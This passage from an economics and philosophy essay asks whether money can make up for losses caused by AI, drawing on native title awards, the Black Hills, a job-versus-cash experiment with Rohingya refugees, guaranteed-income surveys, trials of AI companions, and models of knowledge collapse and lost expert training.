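The last column shows that the judges did not apply a set price. At the Timber Creek rate, the Yindjibarndi would have received about A$576 million, which Burley called excessive. He gave weight to factors such as the 124 heritage sites the mine had completely destroyed, the land's pristine state before mining, and the Yindjibarndi's belief that the spirits living there had fled. Market value offered almost no guidance, because the economic loss was only about A$100,000.

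A$150 million is roughly A$150,000 for each of about 1,000 Yindjibarndi people. Nothing in the judgment implies that this leaves them as well off as before. One witness, Middleton Cheedy, said that the mine "is like a death for me". *Federal Court issues orders in landmark native title compensation case* (Torre, 2026) reports that the Yindjibarndi chief executive, Michael Woodley, expressed some disappointment with the ruling. These awards may not be compensation in the economist's sense. They are closer to what Goodin calls solace. They can still be right, because refusing to name any sum would in effect have set it at zero and given the next mining company less reason to hold back.

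The approach would be hard to apply to AI. Burley could point to 36 leases and licences and to the company that held them, whereas with AI, thousands of firms and agencies may each do a little to weaken a town's social life. His judgment was generous, but it awarded nothing for a bitter split among the Yindjibarndi over whether to make an agreement with Fortescue. He found that the company's conduct had not been shown to cause the split and that native title law did not cover it. AI might cause a similar loss of trust between neighbours.

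### Three reasons to refuse

People may turn money down for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different response. One is that no amount of money could make up for their loss.

- **No sum is enough.** The person would refuse a larger amount, a politer offer and a better payer. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues that a lost homeland is like this for the people of small island states. Both of Goodin's kinds of compensation fail there, and the ends-displacing kind may add to the harm.
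- **The offer insults.** The person objects to what the payment expresses. An apology or a matching sacrifice may help, as it did with the absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, separates payments that express regret from payments that merely restore a loss, and an identical sum can be either.
- **The payer is not trusted.** The person doubts that the money will keep coming, or that the payer is honest about the harm. Outside control may then do more than a larger cheque.

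Distrust is the easiest of the three reasons to overlook. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about a waste site at Yucca Mountain. An annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition, which depended on how seriously people took the risk to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested strict federal standards and local control over how the site operated. A worker who turns down a guaranteed income funded by AI companies could have any of the three reasons, and would give the same answer in each case if a survey asked only how much money they would accept.

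Often the reasons mix, as in the case of the Black Hills of South Dakota. An 1868 treaty reserved the hills for the Sioux, but the United States took them in 1877, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus a century of interest, about $105 million in all. The tribes have never accepted the money, although some of their reservations are among the poorest places in the country. With further interest the fund has grown to well over $1 billion, and some recent press estimates put it near $2 billion.

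Tribal leaders say the Black Hills were never for sale, which sounds like the claim that no sum is enough. Many Sioux also think that taking the money would legitimize a theft, which makes the offer an insult. The refusal is partly a bargaining position too, because it keeps up the pressure for the land itself. But a nation's refusal doesn't show what each member would accept. In 2009, for example, a group of Sioux sued unsuccessfully to make the government pay the money out.

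A bill that Senator Bill Bradley introduced in 1985 would have helped to separate these reasons. It would have returned about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the hills to the Sioux. They would have received the same sum of money, but as payment for the years they had lost the use of the hills rather than for the hills themselves. Congress never passed the bill, so nobody found out whether the tribes would have taken the money on those terms.

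## What work gives beyond pay

Researchers have given some people a job and others the same money without the job. They have also asked workers how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. These studies come close to the kind of test that Bradley's bill would have provided for the Black Hills, and they offer more direct evidence on whether cash can replace work than exists for any other loss that AI may cause.

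### Marienthal

The research goes back to Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on one textile factory. After the factory closed around 1930, the psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied what happened to the villagers. They did less even though they had more free time, and borrowed only about half as many books from the village library, for example. One woman wanted the factory back, and not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

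Jahoda later argued that a job supplies five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in some common purpose. She thought losing these was the main reason unemployment makes people miserable. Another psychologist, David Fryer, replied that the main reason was poverty, because people who are short of money cannot plan ahead or decide much about their own lives. If Fryer was right, a large enough payment would repair most of the damage. The evidence from Marienthal cannot settle the argument, since the villagers lost their wages and their work at the same time.

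Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the subject, reviewed the later research in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) and concluded that both were partly right. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain predicted wellbeing best. Status, time structure and common purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. In Europe, unemployed people don't generally see less of their friends and family. They do give up clubs and outings, but largely because they can't afford them.

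So money may help people have company, even though company might seem the hardest thing for money to replace. But these studies measure how much contact people have, not with whom. The bookkeeper might see as many people as before and still miss her colleagues.

Job loss can also raise the risk of death. Chan and colleagues cite a study of plant closures in Denmark in which workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die that year, and still 11% more likely twenty years later. Denmark's generous benefits don't replace a whole wage, so this evidence doesn't separate the effect of losing income from the effect of losing work either.

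### A job or the same money

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did separate them. In late 2019 they recruited 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work. They assigned neighbourhoods at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- **Control:** 165 people received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey.
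- **Cash:** 165 people received 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for answering the same survey.
- **Work:** 415 people earned the same 450 taka, on average, by working three days a week.

The job was to go round the neighbourhood four times a day and record on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day. The cash payment of 450 taka probably at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

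The table shows how far each group ended up above the control group, in standard deviations for the separate measures. The overall index combines these four measures with stress, sense of control and sense of stability.

| Measure | Work | Cash | Statistically clear difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall index | 0.21 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Freedom from depression | 0.24 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 | Yes |
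| Sociability | 0.17 | 0.08 | No |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 | No |

The 0.06 effect of cash is not statistically different from zero. Refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 more depressed than the others, so the benefit of the job was nearly as large as the harm from that loss. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where people can't easily fake a good score to please an interviewer.

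Cash did almost as well as work on life satisfaction, but not on the other measures. A government that tracked only life satisfaction would have missed a large difference in depression.

The experiment does not show how much cash would have matched the job, because nobody received more than the wage. If every taka had the same effect on the overall index, matching the job would have taken almost four times as much extra cash. But the estimated effect of cash is so uncertain that the true multiple could be as low as about 1.4, or it could be that no amount would have been enough.

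After the eight weeks, the workers got a surprise offer of one more week. Each stated the lowest wage they would accept. The researchers drew a wage at random and hired everyone who had asked for that much or less, so overstating their minimum could only lose them the job. According to the paper's introduction, 69% were willing to work for nothing. When offered 200 taka to answer a brief survey instead, 77% of this group still chose the unpaid work, so about 53% of all the workers gave up money in order to work. The detailed results give slightly different figures, 70% and 55%.

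The abstract gives a third figure, 66%, for those who would forgo cash payments to keep working for free. It matches neither of the others, although Hussam and colleagues had already used it in a 2021 version. It seems safest to say that about seven in ten would have worked unpaid and a little over half turned down money to do so.

Someone who gives up 200 taka for a week of work that normally pays 450 values the job itself at 44% or more of its wage. The bookkeeper's extra $20,000 is 40% of her wage, so that invented figure may be plausible. However, giving up one week's money is easier than giving up a lifetime's.

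The results from the camps may well not apply to an office in Manchester. The refugees had almost nothing else to do. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% qualified as depressed at the start. The job was easy to like, with a considerate employer and less than eight hours of work a week. Only five people in each neighbourhood took part, so having a job may also have set them apart. Hussam and colleagues call their result a proof of concept.

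The researchers also looked for why the job helped, though they could not test most of the possible reasons by experiment. Company at work does not seem to have been the reason, because the workers' extra conversations took place on their days off. Giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference either. The most likely reason is standing in the family. When asked to rank themselves against the most valued member of their household, men ranked themselves higher if they had the job and, less certainly, lower if they had only the cash. For women, the estimated effects were positive in both groups. In this conservative community, men were expected to provide for their families, and apparently being able to pay for things with the cash was not enough to make them providers.

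### How much it would take to leave

In richer countries there is only survey evidence. For *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at both Google DeepMind and Oxford. More in Common asked workers whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income, set at different percentages of their salary in steps of ten points up to 120%. The lowest percentage at which they would leave counted as their price.

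Most would leave for their full salary or less. The median price was 70% of salary among workers who cared mainly about pay, and 80% among those who valued the job for its own sake. These people may still value their work beyond the wage, but leaving would give them back the whole working day, which they judged to be worth more than the non-wage benefits they would lose. Unlike the bookkeeper, they could therefore be compensated with less than their lost wages.

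But a fifth of workers would stay even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. The survey offered no more than that, so it can't show whether a higher amount would persuade them. The bookkeeper would count among the refusers, though she would leave for $70,000, which is 140% of her salary. Others may have refused because they doubted the payments would last, which has nothing to do with loving their jobs.

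Distrust of this sort may be common. In a survey of over 1,000 people in 60 countries, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% a guaranteed income (TIME, 2026). A researcher interviewed by TIME thought people were more confident of getting ahead through work than of getting a good, stable income from an AI economy. Yet the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that only 26.6% of respondents thought their current job met their own definition of a good one.

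The refusers are also hard to identify in advance. Jacobs put their share at 21% of low earners, 18% of middle earners and 22% of high earners, and it was only slightly higher among white-collar than blue-collar workers. If a government replaced everyone's salary in full, most people would gain, but at least a fifth would feel worse off, and paying certain occupations more would not fix this.

The answers may make leaving a job look easier than it would be if AI replaced the worker. Respondents imagined choosing to leave while their colleagues stayed and other employers were still hiring. A worker whom AI replaces doesn't get to choose, and is closer to Goodin's homeowner, who finds that a stranger has already sold the house.

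### Losing the meaning and keeping the job

A worker may lose something even if the firm never replaces her. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) uses an economic model to show how. He assumes that people value both producing something useful at work and the difference their own effort makes.

A translator might put hospital letters into patients' languages. If her letters are worth 100 to the patients, and a slower colleague's would have been worth 40, the difference she makes is 60. Then a company demonstrates software whose letters would be worth 95. The hospital doesn't buy it, so she goes on translating and the patients get the same letters, but the difference she makes is now only 5. Her work is still useful, but the patients could get letters almost as good without her.

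Suppose she could earn $50,000 in a dull job but does this one for $40,000 because its meaning is worth $10,000 a year to her. After the demonstration, the meaning is worth only $2,000, so the hospital has to pay $48,000 to keep her or anyone like her, and the loss falls on the hospital. If the software costs $45,000 a year to run, it used to cost more than employing her but now costs less, and its developer can charge the hospital up to $3,000 on top. She leaves for the dull job and is no worse off than before. If the developer charges the full $3,000, the hospital pays $8,000 more than it used to for the same letters. The developer gains only $3,000 of that, so the two together are $5,000 worse off than if nobody had invented the software. As Gans points out, the developer profits partly from the damage its own demonstration does.

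The loss can also be missing from wage figures. If an old contract already paid the translator $48,000, she was earning $8,000 more than she needed to stay. The demonstration wipes out that advantage, but she keeps her job at the same pay. A programme that pays people when they lose their jobs would give her nothing.

This is a theoretical model. For evidence, Gans draws on a 2024 study of robots in twenty European countries by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026). Robot use rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, which was associated with a 3.5% fall in how meaningful the average worker found their job. That is a small effect for such a large increase, though AI might threaten tasks that people take more pride in.

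We also can't use the model to find out whether money makes up for lost meaning, because it assumes that a higher wage will do so. If the translator were one of Jacobs's refusers, $48,000 might not keep her content. It is also odd to count her full loss as a harm. If the software had existed for years and she hadn't heard of it, the demonstration corrected a mistake, and people aren't usually owed compensation for learning the truth.

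Gans's most troubling result is that developers can have extra reason to automate meaningful tasks, because removing the meaning raises the wage that the machine has to beat. But when Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 American workers rate 171 tasks for *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, the more pointless a task felt, the more the workers wanted AI to take it over. They may not get what they want, since Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the tasks most exposed to AI often involve creativity, initiative and enjoyment.

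### Money on top of a job

The largest trials of guaranteed income had more encouraging results. The OpenResearch trial gave recipients $1,000 a month and a comparison group of about 2,000 people $50. The recipients worked slightly less and spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They felt less stress and mental distress than the comparison group in the first year, but the benefit was gone by the second.

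The German pilot, which the charity Mein Grundeinkommen ran with the research institute DIW Berlin, was more generous and much smaller. From 2021 it paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years and compared them with about 1,580 others. All of them were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone. Both groups kept working about 40 hours a week. The recipients were more satisfied with their lives, their mental health improved, and they slept more and spent more time with other people.

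Neither the German trial nor the American one tested whether money can make up for the loss of a job, because nobody had to give up a job to get the money. Both trials are evidence against the fear that people with a guaranteed income will stop working. But anyone who knows the payments end after three years has a good reason to keep a job, whether or not it means anything to them.

Lottery winners don't face that problem, and most of them keep working too. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% did so. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many winners used the money to make work more flexible. Some Swedes took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. In Jacobs's survey, most people would leave for a guaranteed salary, but they would have lost that income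 by staying, whereas lottery winners can have both the money and the job. It seems that many people would like to work if it cost them nothing, but far fewer would give up a year's salary to do so.

### Retirement and other sources of meaning

Retired people are the best evidence that life without a job can go well. In large American surveys, over 90% of them are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that about 70% felt much the same as before, about 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% felt steadily better. It found no group that felt permanently worse, though it left out anyone who died within about eight years of retiring. However, retirement seems to speed up the loss of memory and other mental abilities.

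The effect of retirement depends greatly on whether people chose it. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, and Chan and colleagues report that their wellbeing falls much as it does for the unemployed. Unemployed people, by contrast, can become happier when they reach retirement age. Their income and daily routine stay the same, and the only change is that nobody expects them to have a job any more.

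This suggests that part of what the unemployed lose is respectability, which depends on whether other people work. Paying one unemployed man doesn't change the fact that he is the one on his street without a job. If AI took nearly everyone's job, he might not need compensation for that part of the loss. The worst case for status is therefore a half-automated economy, in which most people still work and look down on those who don't.

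Some philosophers think the worry about losing meaning is exaggerated. John Danaher argues that people can find achievement, community and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more often if jobs didn't take up their time. Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, argues that the tie between work and meaning depends on the person, the job, the place and the period. People may find meaning in their jobs mainly because that is where they spend their days. Some evidence that people can find meaning outside jobs comes from older adults, for whom even one or two hours of volunteering a week is associated with better health and a stronger sense of purpose.

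Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that a meaningful life need not depend on work. His reply has two parts, both about people who lose their jobs while society still revolves around work. One is that other activities don't carry the same weight in such a society. A job gives people colleagues, equipment and an organisation that help them do something useful. A nurse who loses her hospital job, for example, can't carry on nursing as a hobby. A job also marks people as contributing members of society.

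The other part is about the person. Scripter argues that activities become meaningful through a person's history with them. A man who has spent thirty years becoming a good cabinetmaker has a reputation, habits of judgement and a picture of himself that grew out of that work. He could take up choral singing, which might be excellent for him, but he would be a beginner. In Goodin's terms, singing would displace his ends, because it would give him a new pursuit without restoring his means to the old one. Scripter concludes that nothing can make up for some of these losses.

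That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Many retired people have also given up their life's work, and they are mostly content. Scripter could answer that they chose when to stop and that their careers had reached an end, and the figures on forced retirement support that answer. But his argument applies far less to today's children, who have no careers to lose. It is a reason to slow the change and give particular help to people in mid-career, but it doesn't show that life in a society without jobs would permanently have less meaning.

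Contributing to society may be the one exception. *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'* argues that people could in principle get every benefit of work elsewhere except this one. Volunteering may not replace it, because Gans's reasoning applies to volunteers too. If software is better than a retired volunteer at teaching children to read, the volunteer makes less difference than before. Activities whose value never depended on being needed are safer. People still love playing chess, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. If so, AI would leave people with plenty of absorbing things to do but fewer ways to be useful, and a larger payment wouldn't change that.

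### Paying for jobs instead

A government could spend the money on keeping people in work, but the economic case for this is narrower than it looks. Suppose AI reduces the value of the bookkeeper's work from $50,000 a year to $10,000, and she has a guaranteed income. If she likes the job enough, she can do it for $10,000 without a subsidy, as long as an employer will hire her and the law allows such a low wage. If she wouldn't do it for that wage, she thinks she has better uses for her time.

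A subsidy makes sense when a worker's presence benefits other people. Suppose she would want $15,000 a year to come in, her work is worth $10,000 to her employer, and her presence is worth $8,000 to her colleagues. The total benefit of $18,000 is more than the $15,000 she wants, but the employer will pay only $10,000, so she stays at home. A subsidy of $5,000 would close the gap. Her colleagues face the same choice, and if they all stay at home, they all lose the benefit of each other's presence. Another reason for a subsidy is that people may underestimate what a job does for them until they have tried it.

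If wages can fall towards zero, employers can take advantage of people who are so desperate for something to do that they will work for nothing. Hussam and colleagues make this point about the refugees and suggest that a minimum wage may matter most in such places. But a minimum wage would rule out the bookkeeper's $10,000 job unless the subsidy made up the difference.

The harder problem is whether a job created for the worker's sake can still provide the benefits of an ordinary job. The camp experiment is encouraging because researchers invented the job to study its effects, and it still helped the workers. They were told that aid organisations needed better information about life in the camps. The refugees could have organised something similar themselves but hadn't, so it probably mattered that an employer wanted the results.

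Governments have provided jobs on a larger scale. In 2001 most of the Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones, according to Chan and colleagues, though they also have higher pay, more security and less to do. Some young people there stay unemployed for years waiting for these jobs. The American Civilian Conservation Corps, which put young men to work on conservation projects in the Depression, seems to have lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. Those men did work that the country needed and that no machine could have done.

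A job protected from capable AI would lack that. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that holding AI back to protect people's self-esteem would not work. Gans's model suggests one reason. If the translator knows that the hospital keeps her on out of kindness while better software sits unused, the job still gets her out of the house and among colleagues, but it can't make her feel needed. Her family might also stop seeing it as a real job, and in the camps the family's respect seems to have mattered most.

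Sharing out the work that still needs people might do better. The refugees benefited from less than eight hours of work a week, and many volunteers from one or two, so a small amount of necessary work could be enough for many people. Some jobs would be much easier to share than others. Ten people can easily take turns visiting the housebound, but a surgeon who operated for only four hours a week would soon lose the skill.

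## Personal ties, shared skills and culture

Governments can share out work and compensate workers individually for lost jobs. This is harder with friendships, crafts and languages, because their value to each person depends on how many others take part. When someone takes a payment and drops out, the people who stay also lose something.

### A choir that dissolves

Suppose a village choir has 40 singers, and each values membership at $50 a year for every singer in the choir. Membership is then worth $2,000 a year to each singer, or $80,000 to all 40. A company offers to pay people to spend rehearsal evenings at home testing its AI music tutor. Ten singers accept $2,100 a year each, which is $100 more than the choir is worth to them. With 30 singers left, membership is worth only $1,500 to each, so the next ten accept $1,600. Ten more accept $1,100, and the last ten accept $600.

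Each singer received more than the choir was worth to her on the day she left. But the company pays a total of $54,000 a year for a choir that was worth $80,000 a year to its singers. Only the first ten to leave are better off than at the start, and the last ten are each $1,400 a year worse off.

This happens because each of the remaining singers loses $50 whenever someone leaves, and the company pays nothing for that loss. When the first ten left, the other 30 lost $15,000 between them. If the company had also been required to cover this loss, the first ten singers would have cost it $36,000 instead of $21,000, and it might have left the choir alone.

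An extra $1,400 a year might make up for what the last ten singers lost, but it wouldn't bring back the choir. A singer who wanted to return would need 39 other people to come back on the same evening, and she couldn't make that happen with her own payment.

Clubs also close for good reasons, and people who leave a choir may start a football team. The example describes a real loss only if they take up activities they do alone.

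### Buying replacements for company

In the early 2000s the economists Stefano Bartolini and Luigi Bonatti built models of growth on a similar mechanism. In their models, people get some things free from nature and from one another, such as clean air, safe streets and company. Growth damages these free goods, so people work more to buy replacements, such as burglar alarms, paid childcare and home entertainment. The extra work and spending count as growth and do further damage.

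*The Solaria Syndrome* (Antoci, Sabatini and Sodini, 2010) models the relationship between technology and social life. Solaria is a planet in Isaac Asimov's novels whose few inhabitants live far apart, served by robots, and can hardly bear to meet. In the model, wellbeing depends on material goods and on "relational" goods, which people get from each other's company. In the published version (2012), material goods can meet some social needs or at least make up for a lack of contact. An earlier paper, *Will growth and technology destroy social interaction?* (Antoci, Sabatini and Sodini, 2009), found that an economy may settle into different long-run states, depending partly on how much social capital it starts with.

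A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose an evening out is worth 10 to a person if everyone else in town goes out, 5 if half of them do, and so on in proportion. An evening at home with something she has bought is worth 4. If half the town goes out, going out is the better choice, so more people join in until everyone goes out and gets 10. Now suppose home entertainment improves, perhaps because it includes an AI companion, and an evening at home is worth 6. If half the town goes out, an evening out is still worth only 5, so people begin to stay in. This makes going out less attractive to the rest, and everyone ends up at home with 6 instead of 10.

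Output has risen because people now pay for their evening entertainment. They are also better off than when half the town went out, so they may well think the technology has done them good, although without it they would have reached 10. A town where everyone already goes out would not switch, because going out there is worth 10 to each person and a paid-for evening is worth 6.

Technology can also revive social life. If software that helps people find each other raises the value of an evening out from 10 to 15 when the whole town takes part, going out is worth 7.5 when half the town does, and people start going out again. Antoci and colleagues also find paths on which social life and private output grow together, and conclude that technology may support "socially sustainable" growth.

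There is some evidence that private entertainment weakens social life. Benjamin Olken compared villages in Java whose television reception differed because of the mountains around them. Where reception was better, people took part in fewer social groups and trusted others less, though village government seemed no worse. Sabatini and others later found that fast broadband in Britain reduced volunteering and political activity, though it does not seem to have weakened ties with family and friends.

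There is much less evidence that a declining social life then makes people work and spend more. If this were a main cause of economic growth, working hours in rich countries should have risen, but they have fallen a great deal over the past century. The loop may operate in particular places or activities without driving growth across a whole economy.

### AI companions

An AI companion is the most direct private replacement for human company, and many people already use one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so every week.

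The most direct test of whether AI can replace a person comes from the University of British Columbia. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with an AI friend called Sam, or write a one-sentence diary entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood more than the diary did, but it reduced loneliness no more than the diary. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give support as well as get it. If so, a friend provides, among other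 things, the chance to be useful, which is also hard to replace when someone loses a job.

Other trials mostly found similar results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for 21 days. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

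In a larger trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version adjusted to be warm and seek a relationship, and others got a cool, formal one. People who got the warm version felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were keener to have an AI companion in future. Their social health, a measure that combines loneliness with contact with family and friends, was only 0.04 standard deviations better, which is not distinguishable from zero. People found the warm version more engaging at first, but most of that advantage faded. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it shows that making a chatbot warmer doesn't help much, but it can't show whether using one helps.

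The same limitation affects *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants' loneliness and time with other people both fell very slightly, but the trial had no comparison group, so the season might explain both changes. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to chat, and people may chat for longer because they are lonely.

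Using an AI companion for a few minutes a day over a few weeks is too little to show whether companions displace friends. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The link between chatbot use and in-person time was modest, with one standard deviation more use associated with about 0.15 standard deviations less in-person time. The study measured both at the same point, so some people may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends.

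These studies leave out the people an AI companion might help most. The Canadian students lived among thousands of people their own age, and more than half of the participants in Fang's trial were married or in a relationship. Without a chatbot, a widower who can't leave his house may just watch television. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that a short session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Elizabeth Dunn, the Canadian study's senior author, also thinks AI companions could be valuable to isolated elderly people.

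This is a good argument, and it would be wrong to deny such people an AI companion just because students do better with each other. But *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research suggesting that heavy, dependent use is most likely to worsen loneliness in people who already lack support, so those with the most to gain may also run the greatest risk. In the Canadian trial, each student also helped the other, and two lonely people lose that mutual help if they both settle for a chatbot.

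For people who have others around them, an AI companion is a partial substitute for human company, since it lifts their mood but has not made them less lonely over several weeks. It may be a fairly good substitute for people with nobody, but these trials didn't test that. Money is also a partial substitute, because it pays for outings and free time. Recipients in the German basic income trial spent more time with other people, but they could do so only because those people were there.

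### Knowledge collapse

Shared knowledge also needs contributors, although most people who use it never meet them. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault mainly wants to repair her own system, but if she then describes the solution on a public forum, thousands of strangers can use it. She has nothing to post if an AI system repairs the fault for her.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice can reduce the general knowledge people share. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Learning produces both at once, but people learn to handle their own case and ignore their tiny contribution to shared knowledge. When AI gives them advice on their case, they make less effort to learn, and shared general knowledge shrinks.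 Advice on a particular case is useless without general knowledge, so the AI's advice eventually loses its value too.

Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge and *E* the community's total learning effort in a period. The stock in the next period, *X*′, follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *λE*) + *v*,

where *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds and *v* is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. When the stock is small, keeping it steady takes effort in proportion to *X*². The effort people actually make is in proportion to *X* to the power *ε*/2. Here *ε* is the elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage by which people increase their effort when its reward rises by 1%.

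If *ε* is 6 and the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, but people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. If *ε* is 2, their effort only halves, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so it recovers. The threshold is an elasticity of 4. Above it, knowledge declines to nothing if the stock falls below a critical level. More accurate AI raises that level, and once AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

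Below an elasticity of 4 there is no trap, but better AI still reduces the stock of knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, beyond some level of accuracy, this loss outweighs the benefit of better advice. They suggest that a regulator could suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently limit its accuracy by adding noise. This would be very hard to get right, because in a very large community with an elasticity of 6, the best accuracy is 86% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. It would also mean deliberately giving sick people worse advice. They also find that pooling knowledge better, through open archives and active forums, always helps, which is easier to act on.

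Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity on which all this depends. A value of 4 seems high, since most estimates of how much people's working hours respond to pay are below 1, although people may give up studying more readily than earning. The Stone Center, the research centre that published the paper, says in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), that mandatory training also keeps effort up. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model appears and vanishes all at once, with no older people to teach the young.

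The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is even more doubtful. AI already adds some in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI supplies new general knowledge at a steady rate, the stock of that knowledge can no longer fall to zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. Their original assumption fits better where checking is slow or expensive. Treating advice as useless to anyone without background knowledge is also odd, since a patient can benefit from the right prescription without knowing any pathology.

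The best evidence for the mechanism comes from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study which found that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They warn that people may be solving the same problems in private chats and company wikis, and may be spending the time they save on harder problems that add more to public knowledge.

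AI is a good substitute for a forum for the person asking a question, but only a partial one for the next person, who would have found the answer there. Money can help only if it pays for contributions. Suppose a programmer values the hour it takes to write up a solution at $60, and the write-up would save 200 other people $5 each. It is worth $1,000 to them, but she has no financial reason to write it. A $60 fee would be enough, whereas a basic income would not change her incentives.

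### Where experts come from

Many skills are never shared on forums because they are hard to write down. People learn them by working beside someone more skilled. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Enrique Ide, in which firms that automate entry-level tasks can interrupt this learning and slow long-term growth.

Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $80,000 a year for work worth $60,000. It accepts the $20,000 loss because he will be valuable in five years. Once AI can do his work for $5,000, training him costs the firm $75,000 a year, and a rival can still hire him away once he is good. Every firm wants there to be experienced lawyers in ten years but would prefer that another firm train them.

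The shortage takes a long time to appear. In a hypothetical profession of 10,000 experts who each work for 30 years after ten years of training, about 333 retire every year. If employers stop taking trainees, people already in training keep the numbers steady for a decade. After 15 years, one expert in six is missing, and employers start taking trainees again. But the new trainees need ten years to qualify, and by then half the experts have gone.

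*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how managers can overlook this. They see AI produce what looks like skilled work, conclude that they no longer need the skill, and discover their mistake when something unusual breaks. Rohde's argument includes no new data and relies partly on a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Today's systems are much better, which weakens that evidence, but the argument about training still holds because the better AI becomes at junior work, the less reason firms have to hire juniors.

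Firms may already be hiring fewer young workers. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to other workers. Some economists attribute part of the fall to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic.

If AI can soon do the experts' work as well, a shortage of experts will not reduce output, and money can buy what they used to provide. But society would lack people who can tell when the AI is wrong, and they have no obvious substitute. AI tutors might train some by letting beginners practise on thousands of simulated cases. A government can also pay employers to take trainees, as the United States does when it funds the training of hospital doctors.

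### Who carries a culture

In 1999 the economist David Throsby proposed that economists treat culture as a kind of capital. In his sense, cultural capital is anything that has cultural value in addition to any economic value. (Sociologists use the same term for the education and tastes that give people status.) Throsby's kind can be tangible, like a temple or a painting, or intangible, like a language, songs or customs. Like a building, it provides services every year and decays if nobody looks after it.

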